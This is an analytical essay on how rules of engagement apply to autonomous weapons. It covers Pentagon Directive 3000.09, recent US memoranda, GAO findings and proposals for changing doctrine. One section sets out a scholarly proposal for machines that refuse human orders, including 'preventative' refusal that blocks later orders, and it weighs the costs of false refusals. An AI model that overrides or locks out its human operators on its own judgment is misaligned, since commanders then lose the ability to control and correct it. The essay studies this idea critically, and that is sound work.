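No method currently exists to verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision to escalate, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control therefore could not realistically be enforced between states that relied on such models. This objection is persuasive for a promise about how a model will reason, but less so for a rule about distance, jamming or warning shots, because the other side can observe whether vehicles follow the rule without inspecting their software. Observation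 would still reveal only past behaviour, and a software update could change that behaviour overnight.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. No official could use it to stop a 15-second exchange of fire. It could help in the hours afterward, when a government that has lost ships must decide whether the attack was deliberate. To do so, the channel would have to cover weapons and connect people who can order their forces to hold fire.

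Saying the attack was an accident would not be enough, because a state that had attacked on purpose could say the same. The government responsible would also have to offer something a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give, such as access to the vehicles' data records or the visible withdrawal of the whole fleet. It could do so quickly only if the vehicles had kept those records and still obeyed orders to return.

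## What do current policies require of commanders and designers?

Rival states have few agreed rules for encounters between their armed machines, so limits beyond the law of armed conflict come mainly from each state's own policy. One of the most detailed public policies is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It mentions rules of engagement several times, almost always as rules that the people using a weapon must follow. No provision plainly requires testers to check whether the weapon's own behaviour complies with those rules.

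### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A Department of Defense directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The department does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise that judgment hours before an attack, by choosing what a weapon will search for, where and for how long.

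In June 2026 a Pentagon official described the policy in stricter terms, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If that means a person approves every shot, the directive does not require it, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The phrase could also cover an officer who switches a battery to automatic mode, in which case the statement leaves open who decides on each shot.

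The controls must show operators which actions the system will perform and which they must perform themselves. According to Hawley, the tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shooting did not realise that readying the launchers would let a battery in automatic mode fire. A display that met this requirement might have warned him, provided he could see it from the command centre.

The duty to stop or seek operator input applies to "operational constraints" as well as to limits of time and area. Designers could treat a rule of engagement, such as a ban on firing within five kilometres of a civil air route, as one of these constraints. The duty would then help only if the weapon had accurate data on that day's air routes.

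Most new autonomous weapons need a senior review by three officials. A weapon that has passed needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. New ROE do not by themselves require another review, although a large change in the rules might alter the mission or the targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

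The battery at the airfield would be exempt from this review as an automatic defence, as long as an operator supervised it and it targeted equipment. Such defences must still undergo realistic tests and a legal review. But they skip the senior officials' final checklist, which is the only part of the directive that requires a demonstration involving ROE before a weapon enters service.

### Does anyone test a weapon against its ROE?

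| Requirement in the directive | Who must meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in accordance with ROE | Those who authorise, direct or operate it, and the heads of the major US commands | Human conduct |
| Certify that operators have the training to follow ROE | The armed services and other organisations that develop weapons | Human skill |
| Verify that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow people to follow ROE | Three senior officials, only for weapons that need their review | People and weapon together |
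| Review the weapon's legality | The developing organisation and its lawyers | Domestic and international law, with no mention of ROE |
| Test the weapon under realistic conditions | The developing organisation and its testers | The weapon's performance and its risk of unintended engagements |

The senior officials' check comes closest to requiring tests of whether the weapon itself complies with the ROE. It covers the ROE that apply or that officials can reasonably expect to apply. A commander can hardly follow ROE with a weapon that breaks them on its own, so a thorough demonstration would have to include how the weapon behaves. But officials could also accept a much weaker demonstration, in which trained operators handle the weapon correctly in a few standard situations.

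ROE also affect testing through the definition of an "unintended engagement", which is any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the ROE allow. Shooting down the passenger aircraft at the airfield would count, even though the battery followed its settings. The definition is useful because it is based on what the commander wanted. But testers can measure the risk only if their trials include cases like Wednesday's, in which the facts change after the crew has entered its criteria.

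The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives detailed instructions for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems but never mentions ROE. Test plans must satisfy Directive 3000.09 "when applicable". Testers must withhold some of their data from the developers and include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs. They must also measure how often a system performs unintended tasks and whether its users notice unexpected behaviour in time to react.

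Testers could use these methods to check a system against ROE by loading a set of rules, staging an encounter, and recording whether the system fired when the rules forbade it. The manual omits such trials, leaving the choice to whoever writes the test plan. Testers may still run them under secret plans for particular weapons or during earlier stages of testing, which have their own guide, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

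Standard measures of accuracy are a poor substitute. One that the manual requires is precision, the share of a system's positive identifications that are correct:

*precision = real attackers identified as attackers ÷ everything identified as an attacker*

Suppose the airfield battery identifies 20 aircraft as attackers during a trial in closed airspace, and all 20 are attackers (the figures are invented). Its precision is 100%. After the civil air route reopens, the same software identifies 25 aircraft as attackers, but five are passenger aircraft with broken transponders. Its precision falls to 80%. Even a battery with perfect precision could break its ROE, for example by firing at a correctly identified enemy helicopter in an area where the rules forbid attacks. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

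The directive requires the services to monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for further tests. Such monitoring could reveal that a battery designed for closed airspace now regularly operates near airliners. It is unlikely to help when an air route reopens two days after the crew has entered its criteria, because organising new tests takes longer than that.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until testers have mature procedures for them. If a weapon used a language model to interpret its ROE, the directive would apply to the weapon, but the Pentagon's main manual for testing such systems in operation would not cover the model.

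### Orders to move faster

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

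The public text of Hegseth's memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and it cancels neither the directive nor the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memorandum "apparently removed" that requirement, but the text does not support that reading. In June the President ordered an update to the directive, which implies that it was still in force.

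Other parts of the memorandum give better grounds for concern. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the new board might claim the power to waive parts of it. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI officer to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. It is unclear how this fits with the directive's own waiver procedure, under which only the Deputy Secretary can excuse a weapon from senior review. A classified annex may contain further instructions.

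Future Pentagon contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch reported that on 27 February Hegseth ordered the company designated a "supply chain risk", and that its competitor OpenAI accepted the new condition. A lawful-use clause is a looser limit than most ROE. It leaves stricter limits to commanders, which fits the Pentagon's view of the chain of command, but those limits protect people only if they also govern what the software does.

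The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. If an officer was distracted or unsure and did nothing, the attack would then go ahead, as happened with Patriot in automatic mode, whereas the same inaction prevents an attack that a human must initiate.

According to Bloomberg's report in NDTV, the doctrine suggests that faster wars and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for compliance with ROE whatever automated tool they use. This makes clear who is accountable for a wrongful attack, but it does not help a commander judge beforehand whether the tool would follow the rules. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's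 account.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, required a review every year after that, and told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention ROE. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside a system's intended conditions. If the new directive required testing against that definition, the tests could cover events such as the reopened air route.

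The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no revised directive appears to have been made public, so the 2023 edition remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the President's order, fearing that a rapid update would weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths (Gallego 2026). An enemy might also trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking an ally's troops or civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Ordinary tests could miss this danger if they only check whether an enemy can destroy or evade the weapon.

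Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official under President Biden, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the current directive was meant to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that work, but the Army also trusted Patriot in 2003, and that trust contributed to the errors that killed three airmen.

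The Pentagon has also shortened approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memorandum of 28 September, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A corrected version followed in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department said that the September memorandum does not change the rules for using these weapons, but faster approval leaves less time to discover that a weapon cannot follow ROE.

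Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authorisation from Congress and should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What Congress and its auditors have added

Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically and to improve tactical decisions. The GAO asked about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. The results, published on 14 October 2026, appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*:

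| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said project requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

A team that found no risks might have looked less carefully, so identifying risks is not in itself a failure. The answers on monitoring are more worrying because a system's surroundings can change after testing. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

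The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten answers are weak evidence about the rest. Even if the ten were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. The survey also did not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09 or ROE. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI and resolve its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October.

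Congress could turn some of the Pentagon's policy into law, which officials would find harder to waive. As of June 2026, the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported. It would also ban AI from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon would have to give Congress incident reports and details of its safety tests for fully autonomous weapons. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and it did not specify what human judgment would involve, so a commander who approved 1,000 targets in an hour might claim to have exercised it.

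### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a similarly flexible phrase. Its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. The second option resembles the airfield crew's work on Monday, so the British wording alone would not have prevented Wednesday's error.

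NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for testing within defined uses, and the governability principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The principles cover AI in general and do not explain how to test a weapon against ROE. NATO approves ROE for an operation, but members can place stricter national limits on their own forces, so a weapon that several members shared might have to apply different rules depending on which country was using it.

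China's public position mainly concerns which weapons states should ban. A 2022 Chinese paper for UN talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, a lethal system with a working stop button would not be banned, even if nobody could press the button in time. China accepts other autonomous weapons if people can suspend them and they comply with humanitarian law. Little is public about how its forces turn that position into ROE or tests.

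### Is faster fielding worth the risk?

The Pentagon argues that if rivals field better AI first, US forces could lose battles and lives while their own weapons await approval. Hegseth complained in a January speech that the department's staffing and committee cycles take months or years, KJZZ reported. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that innovation can make a new policy outdated within six months. AI might also prevent some mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check a proposed target against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine, which might have helped at Minab.

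Critics doubt that these weapons can distinguish civilians from combatants or notice subtle signs of people's intentions. Human Rights Watch adds that opaque and unpredictable systems make it hard to hold an operator or developer accountable. The Pentagon answers that the operator and the chain of command are responsible. But an operator who had no practical way to foresee an error may have a good defence.

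The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of speed, since a weapon can act quickly in combat without being developed quickly. A close-in gun must fire within seconds, but its designers can spend years testing it. A drone that takes an hour to find its target may have reached the front after only a few weeks of tests. The need for machine speed in combat is therefore a reason to automate a defence, but it doesn't justify less testing.

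Delay still puts lives at risk. Suppose shorter tests bring a new air-defence weapon into service nine months early, and it saves two lives a month, or 18 in total. If the shorter tests add a 10% chance of missing a flaw that kills 50 people, the expected loss is five lives, and early fielding is the better choice. At 40%, the expected loss is 20 lives, and early fielding is the worse choice. These figures are invented, but the chance of missing a flaw would matter just as much in a real decision, and it is hard to estimate without thorough tests. Hegseth's January memorandum gives no estimate of the risk from delay or the risk from shorter tests.

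The counter-drone memorandum requires officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, so troops can use a weapon before its paperwork is complete. These approvals would reduce the harm from an undiscovered flaw if they also restricted where the weapon may fire and what it may fire at.

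## How could doctrine change, and would the proposals work?

Restrictions on where a weapon may fire, and at what, are also the most common proposal for changing doctrine, the accepted methods armed forces use to carry out their tasks. Other proposals are to write rules of engagement for machines, give machines their orders in advance, let them refuse an order, make them behave alike, or ban some of them by treaty. Most of these ideas help much more while someone can still contact the weapon.

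Suppose an army wants to stop enemy lorries from carrying ammunition along ten kilometres of road. At 06:00 it sends a loitering munition, an attack drone that, like Harpy, circles in search of targets. The drone can fly for two hours and may attack any convoy of three or more vehicles. The commander has good reason to think all civilians have left. At 06:40 the enemy jams the link. At 07:00 several hundred refugees in lorries and buses set out along the road from a nearby town. Headquarters sees them on a satellite image but cannot reach the drone.

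The condition of three or more vehicles comes from *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College. Deveraux offers it as a possible setting for weapons that monitor a supply route, and adds that they could keep operating on their own if communications were degraded.

### Limits on targets, area and time

In 2023 a UN group of government experts concluded that states should limit the types of target such weapons can attack, and the duration, area and scale of their operations. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross also wants effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. Under that requirement, the drone on the road would have to stop attacking after 06:40, when nobody could supervise it. It would then not attack the refugees, but it would also miss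 any ammunition lorries that came later.

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, rejects a general duty to supervise. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he proposes seven principles, under which people must decide to start any attack that may kill, know enough about the weapon and its surroundings, and remain responsible for the result. The weapon may then finish the attack by itself, within limits that include area and time. Commanders must act if they find evidence that it is not working as intended.

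Work's main reason is practical. One US bomb dispenser releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own target vehicle within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. He also fears that a strict rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which are less precise and could kill more civilians.

Work's principles would not protect the refugees. An attack meets their requirement for human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. The commander made that decision at 06:00, and a drone that struck the refugees at 07:10 would still be within its area and two-hour limit. Work asks for time limits but does not propose that permission end when the facts behind it change.

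Limits on area and time matter more together than they do separately, because a moving target enlarges the area a weapon has to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing, it searched everywhere the ship could have gone since launch. That area grows with the square of the time:

*area to search = π × (target's speed × time since launch)²*

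A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 177 square nautical miles after 15 minutes, and within about 707 after half an hour.

LOCAAS, a small flying munition, could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, this was partly because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer flight. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

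The risk can be put into a rough formula:

*civilian convoys wrongly matched = area × hours × civilian convoys per square kilometre per hour × chance of a wrong match*

Suppose one civilian convoy an hour crosses every 100 square kilometres, and the software mistakes 5% of them for targets (both figures are invented). A weapon that searched 160 square kilometres for an hour would mistake an average of 0.08 convoys for targets. Halving both the area and the time would cut that to 0.02. But if people flee and civilian traffic rises twentyfold, the average under the tighter limits would rise to 0.4. Planners have to set the limits using the traffic they expect.

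A limit on target types is less sensitive to such surprises. If the drone could attack only tracked vehicles, the refugees in their lorries would be safe at any hour, even if nobody had foreseen them. But most ammunition lorries would be safe too. Deveraux mentions a possible ban on attacking people and wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, which would rule out attacks on most of the convoys in his own supply-route example.

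ARI wants Congress to require a five-second minimum, which would protect time for a person at the end of the process but would not set an expiry date on the permission. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defences that must act without delay would be exempt. Semi-autonomous operation would become the default, and anyone who wanted to remove the person would have to justify it.

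The figure comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. They need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies ARI cites was a laboratory study of drivers in automated driving, a task quite different from identifying an aircraft during an attack.

ARI accepts that time alone is not enough. It puts the time available in the Tornado shooting at less than ten seconds, but the British official summary gives the Patriot crew about a minute. Even a minute did not help, because the crew had no information that contradicted the screen. On the road, nobody could use the five seconds once the link had failed. The drone could then attack only under a waiver. A commander who expected jamming would probably seek one, since ARI itself calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy.

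### ROE written for a machine

Most public policies call for human control over lethal force without defining that control. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks ROE are a good place to define it, because drafters write them for a particular mission. The rules could set a zone, permitted tasks, time checks, and permitted and prohibited targets. They could allow more autonomy in one phase of an operation than in another. They could also require the system to flag unexpected events and the operator to refer unforeseen situations to a superior.

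The drone on the road can flag the refugees, but nobody would receive the alert. The drafters could address this by making an unexpected event a reason to hold fire. Suppose planners expect two convoys an hour on average, arriving at random. The chance of eight or more in an hour is then about one in 900, so a count of eight would suggest that something has changed. This rule would work even if the drone had no link and could not recognise refugees. However, the drone might already have attacked the first lorries it saw before the count reached eight. An enemy who learned of the rule could also send empty lorries up and down the road until the drone stopped attacking.

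Vestner sees a difficulty in overseeing such rules. AI may allow a wider range of finely adjusted ROE that change more quickly, and staff may struggle to keep track of who or what is allowed to use force. If 50 drones each received new rules every ten minutes, officers would have 300 sets an hour to check. Writing in 2021, Vestner called any analysis of future military AI tentative. He offers drafters options to choose from, but no model rules that anyone could load and test.

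Deveraux offers a more detailed proposal, built on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. He complains that the Pentagon's directive explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives little guidance on how to use them, and that it uses "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without making clear what commanders must do.

Under his scheme, the people who plan these missions would need a formal qualification, as do the soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. The level of command that could approve a mission would depend on the weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could approve the use of less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every decision for the highest levels of command, because this would leave commanders with a tactical weapon they could rarely use.

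Planners would also complete a checklist with flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact. They would refine the permitted targets on the model of an attack guidance matrix, a table in which artillery staffs set out instructions by phase and type of munition. For the drone on the road, an invented version might look like this:

| Phase | What the drone may attack | Longest time without contact |
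|---|---|---|
| Before the ground attack | Air-defence radars | 60 minutes |
| During the ground attack | Convoys of three or more vehicles | 30 minutes |
| Once civilians begin to leave the town | Tracked vehicles | 15 minutes |

If the ground attack is under way, the drone's permission lasts until 07:10, half an hour after its last contact and ten minutes after the refugees set out. The line about civilians would protect them as soon as that phase began, but the message that starts the phase has to reach the drone over the jammed link. Staff could set the phase to start at a fixed time, but refugees rarely move on schedule.

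Building such a matrix into the software that decides on each engagement would still improve on a single set of criteria for the whole flight. It gives the weapon different permissions at different times and requires planners to write down how long they are willing to lose contact. A 15-minute limit on lost contact throughout the flight would have ended the permission at 06:55. The matrix's weakness is that somebody has to foresee the phases.

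Deveraux applies his framework to three kinds of mission. To hunt important targets, weapons would search areas where planners suspect the enemy is hiding. To protect a unit, a swarm of small drones would block the airspace above it, usually with an operator watching on a tablet. If enemy soldiers were about to overrun the unit, its commander could let the swarm operate alone so the operator could fight. To deny terrain, loitering munitions would form a minefield in the air that a commander could switch off to let friendly or neutral traffic through. This is an advantage over buried mines, as long as the link to the munitions works.

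The most serious problem with the framework is its definition of control. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to accept that planning by a trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement for human judgment, and to define the "loop" so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control. Under that definition, the drone over the refugees would be under human control. This helps establish who must answer for the attack, but because the definition covers every weapon, it doesn't distinguish a drone that someone can stop from one that nobody can reach.

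His plans for accountability are more convincing. He proposes standard investigations and a database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, so that units could learn from one another's errors. But some errors would never reach the database because, as he acknowledges, these weapons may attack without anyone knowing about the strike.

### Orders given in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants commanders to deliberate before the mission, because soldiers can train themselves to react faster but cannot speed up careful thought in the same way.

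Her model is the advance care directive, in which people record what medical treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would set out what an autonomous system may do when no person could follow events. They would first have to work with the system during its development, in exercises and in simulations, until they had good reason to trust it to identify lawful targets. After an accident, investigators could compare the system's actions with the directive.

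Rehearsing at an altered speed is the most original part of the proposal. Cyber defences act too fast for people to follow, so the simulation would slow them down enough for commanders to work through each decision. An underwater vehicle may do nothing of interest for days, so the simulation would speed it up. Trainers would break a swarm's joint behaviour into parts that people can understand.

A simulation running at 60 times normal speed completes the drone's two-hour patrol in two minutes. If refugees appear in 2% of the simulated patrols (an invented figure), planners would need about 150 patrols, or five hours, for a 95% chance of seeing them at least once. They would then have found a gap in the rule before anyone died, and might add a clause telling the drone to hold fire when it detects buses, or people walking beside the vehicles. But if the simulation's designers had left out refugees,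 planners could run it for a year without finding the gap.

The medical comparison is flawed because patients make advance directives about their own bodies and accept the risk that they will later want something else, whereas a commander's directive affects other people's lives, and the refugees have not accepted that risk. Devitt presents the analogy as a way to encourage creative thinking about contracts. She says her proposal is only a method and does not specify the legal or operational limits each directive would need. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

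*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase but draws on how officers lead people. Many Western armed forces follow "mission command", in which a leader states an intent and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide on the method. Hepworth and colleagues think the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They argue that as machines become more capable, people should command them and leave them more of the execution.

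On the road, the commander's intent might be to stop ammunition from reaching the front without harming civilians who are leaving the town. A lieutenant with those instructions would let the buses pass, even if no rule mentioned buses. A machine that has only a list of criteria fails at this kind of judgment, but one that could apply the commander's intent would not need a communications link to make it.

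It is unclear whether a machine could exercise mission command, which relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues compare its principles with what machines can do and answer "Yes and No" for several of them, depending on the context. If engineers turn the commander's intent into fixed conditions before launch, the drone is again following criteria. If a language model interprets the intent in flight, it must cope with missing information, which the models that Li and colleagues tested did poorly. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a vignette, which can clarify the idea but cannot show that a machine would understand what its commander wanted.

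### Should a machine be able to refuse an order?

Soldiers must refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the legal scholars Grimal and Pollard want future machines to refuse them too, under what they call "robot rules of engagement". Arkin's ethical governor checks attacks that a robot's own software proposes. Grimal and Pollard would also have the machine check orders from people, including an order to launch nuclear weapons.

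The machine would run four systems, each with its own task:

| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that the order is genuine |
| 2 | Checks continuously that the target is military, that civilian harm would not be excessive, and that the attackers have taken all practicable precautions |
| 3 | Compares the order with ROE, treaties and national doctrine, and looks for motives such as revenge |
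| 4 | Refuses the order, or carries it out and repeats the checks for as long as necessary |

A machine could refuse an order in three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the person what it has detected and lets them give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but accepts similar ones later. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order at once and blocks similar ones in future.

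These proposals are a response to human error. A machine feels no fear, peer pressure or worry about a court martial, so it could refuse where a soldier might hesitate to. Grimal and Pollard compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max, so the comparison also shows what can go wrong when a machine overrules a person because of bad data.

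Many of the checks would fail if their data were wrong, as would Arkin's governor. A machine that relied on the main targeting database would have approved the strike at Minab.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the machine catches 95% of unlawful orders but wrongly refuses 2% of lawful ones (all invented figures). It would refuse about 21 orders in every 1,000, and only one of those refusals would be right. The other 20 would do little harm under passive refusal, because the officer could repeat the order. But officers who found that refusals were nearly always wrong would soon repeat orders without thinking, including the unlawful one. Preventative refusal would stop them from overriding the machine this way, but it might also stop a crew from defending itself.

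Countries also disagree on which orders soldiers should refuse. Grimal and Pollard write that US soldiers may disobey an order only when it is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. Two allies with the same machine might therefore need it to refuse different orders. Grimal and Pollard leave human dignity out of their test, partly because they think it would be very hard to express in code.

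The whole scheme depends on machines so capable that people could, at first sight, consider them "conscious". If a machine could reliably judge proportionality and detect revenge, much of the problem with applying ROE to machines would already be solved. Until such machines exist, the useful parts of the proposal are the more modest ones, such as confirming that an order is genuine and repeating the checks until the moment of attack.

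### When two weapons disagree

A weapon can also work well alone but fail when used with another. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a scenario set in 2035 in which a surveillance drone spots what looks like a tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, and the other, with equal confidence, classifies it as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from contacting anyone, and their batteries are running low.

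Existing standards mainly govern how machines exchange data, so the two drones can communicate well and still have no agreed way to settle the matter. CNAS therefore wants the Pentagon to explore standards for behaviour, like the procedures human operators learn, so that machines could keep out of one another's way and avoid firing on the same spot at the wrong moment. It also calls for senior officials in each service to take charge of the problem, for testers to coordinate their requirements, and for developers to share simulation tools.

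A standard would have to settle which mistake is worse. Suppose each drone mistakes 5% of friendly carriers for enemy tanks and 10% of enemy tanks for friendly carriers, and their errors are independent (the figures are invented):

| Rule | Friendly carriers attacked | Enemy tanks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One drone decides alone | 5% | 10% |
| Attack only if both drones see an enemy | 0.25% | 19% |
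| Attack if either drone sees an enemy | 9.75% | 1% |

Requiring the drones to agree protects friendly troops very well but lets almost twice as many tanks escape as using one drone would. If friendly and enemy vehicles are equally common in the area, there is about a 35% chance that a vehicle the drones disagree about is friendly. Few commanders would want a machine to fire on those odds, but some might accept them if the vehicle was about to overrun their position.

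Common standards could also make the drones' errors less independent. If every manufacturer trains its drones in the same simulation, a flaw there could make them all miss the same things, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they were right. The disagreement in the CNAS scenario is awkward, but it also provides a warning that uniform machines might not have given. A sensible standard would specify a common response to disagreement without making the drones perceive everything alike.

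### What could a treaty add?

National doctrine binds only one country's forces, but a treaty could bind rivals to the same limits, which might ease the fear that a careful state would lose to a reckless one. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, since 2014. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. According to Deveraux, they had reached consensus only on basic guidelines by January 2026, and he thought binding restrictions were unlikely.

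Devitt reports that the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets and apply force to them. Such a ban is easier to defend than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because software may struggle to tell a fighter from a civilian, or to recognise someone who is surrendering. But it would not protect the refugees, because the drone targets vehicles and the refugees are inside them. Only the Red Cross's separate demand for supervision would protect them.

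States cannot agree on what a treaty should cover. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers Patriot in automatic mode, and 19 countries own Patriot. Experts even disagree on whether a mine counts. The level of human involvement is just as disputed. In 2024 Russia said it was inappropriate to bring "meaningful human control" into the talks because it considered the term political and unrelated to law. The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. More states may accept that wording, but it lets them decide what each context requires.

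Verification is a harder obstacle, because outsiders cannot observe compliance with this kind of limit the way they could with a rule on distance or warning shots. A drone that attacks only the lorry its operator has chosen may look exactly like one that searches for lorries by itself. A treaty could still help without inspections, because it would give lawyers and officers inside each government a firm reason to object and could make companies reluctant to sell a banned weapon.

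### Has anyone tested these proposals?

None of these proposals appears to have been tried as a complete change to doctrine. The closest thing to a test is LOCAAS, which worked technically, but Pentagon leaders still did not trust it over a large area. ARI bases its five-second rule on research into human attention but reports no trial of the rule with weapon crews. Deveraux calls his future missions a thought experiment and assumes better technology than exists today. The arguments for advance directives, command by intent and robot refusal are mainly conceptual.

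Testers could compare the sets of rules without live weapons by running the refugee case in a simulator under each set and counting the civilian convoys attacked and the ammunition lorries missed. They would have to vary when the link fails and when the refugees appear, because a 30-minute limit would protect refugees who set out after 31 minutes but not those who set out after 20.

The table below rates the proposals against the six assumptions about people that underlie ordinary ROE. "Partly" means the proposal replaces some of what a person would do, or limits the harm when the assumption fails. "Link" means the proposal helps only while someone can communicate with the weapon. The ratings are based on the arguments above, not on tests.

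| Proposal | Time to look again | Judgment on the spot | Asking a superior | Changes arrive in time | One engagement at a time | Mistakes noticed before they recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target, area and time | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Five seconds for a human decision | Link | Link | No | Link | No | No |
| ROE written for machines | No | Partly | Link | Link | Partly | Link |
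| Orders given in advance | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Machines that can refuse orders | Partly | Partly | Link | Link | No | Partly |
| Common standards of behaviour | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Treaty that requires supervision | Link | Link | Link | Link | No | Link |
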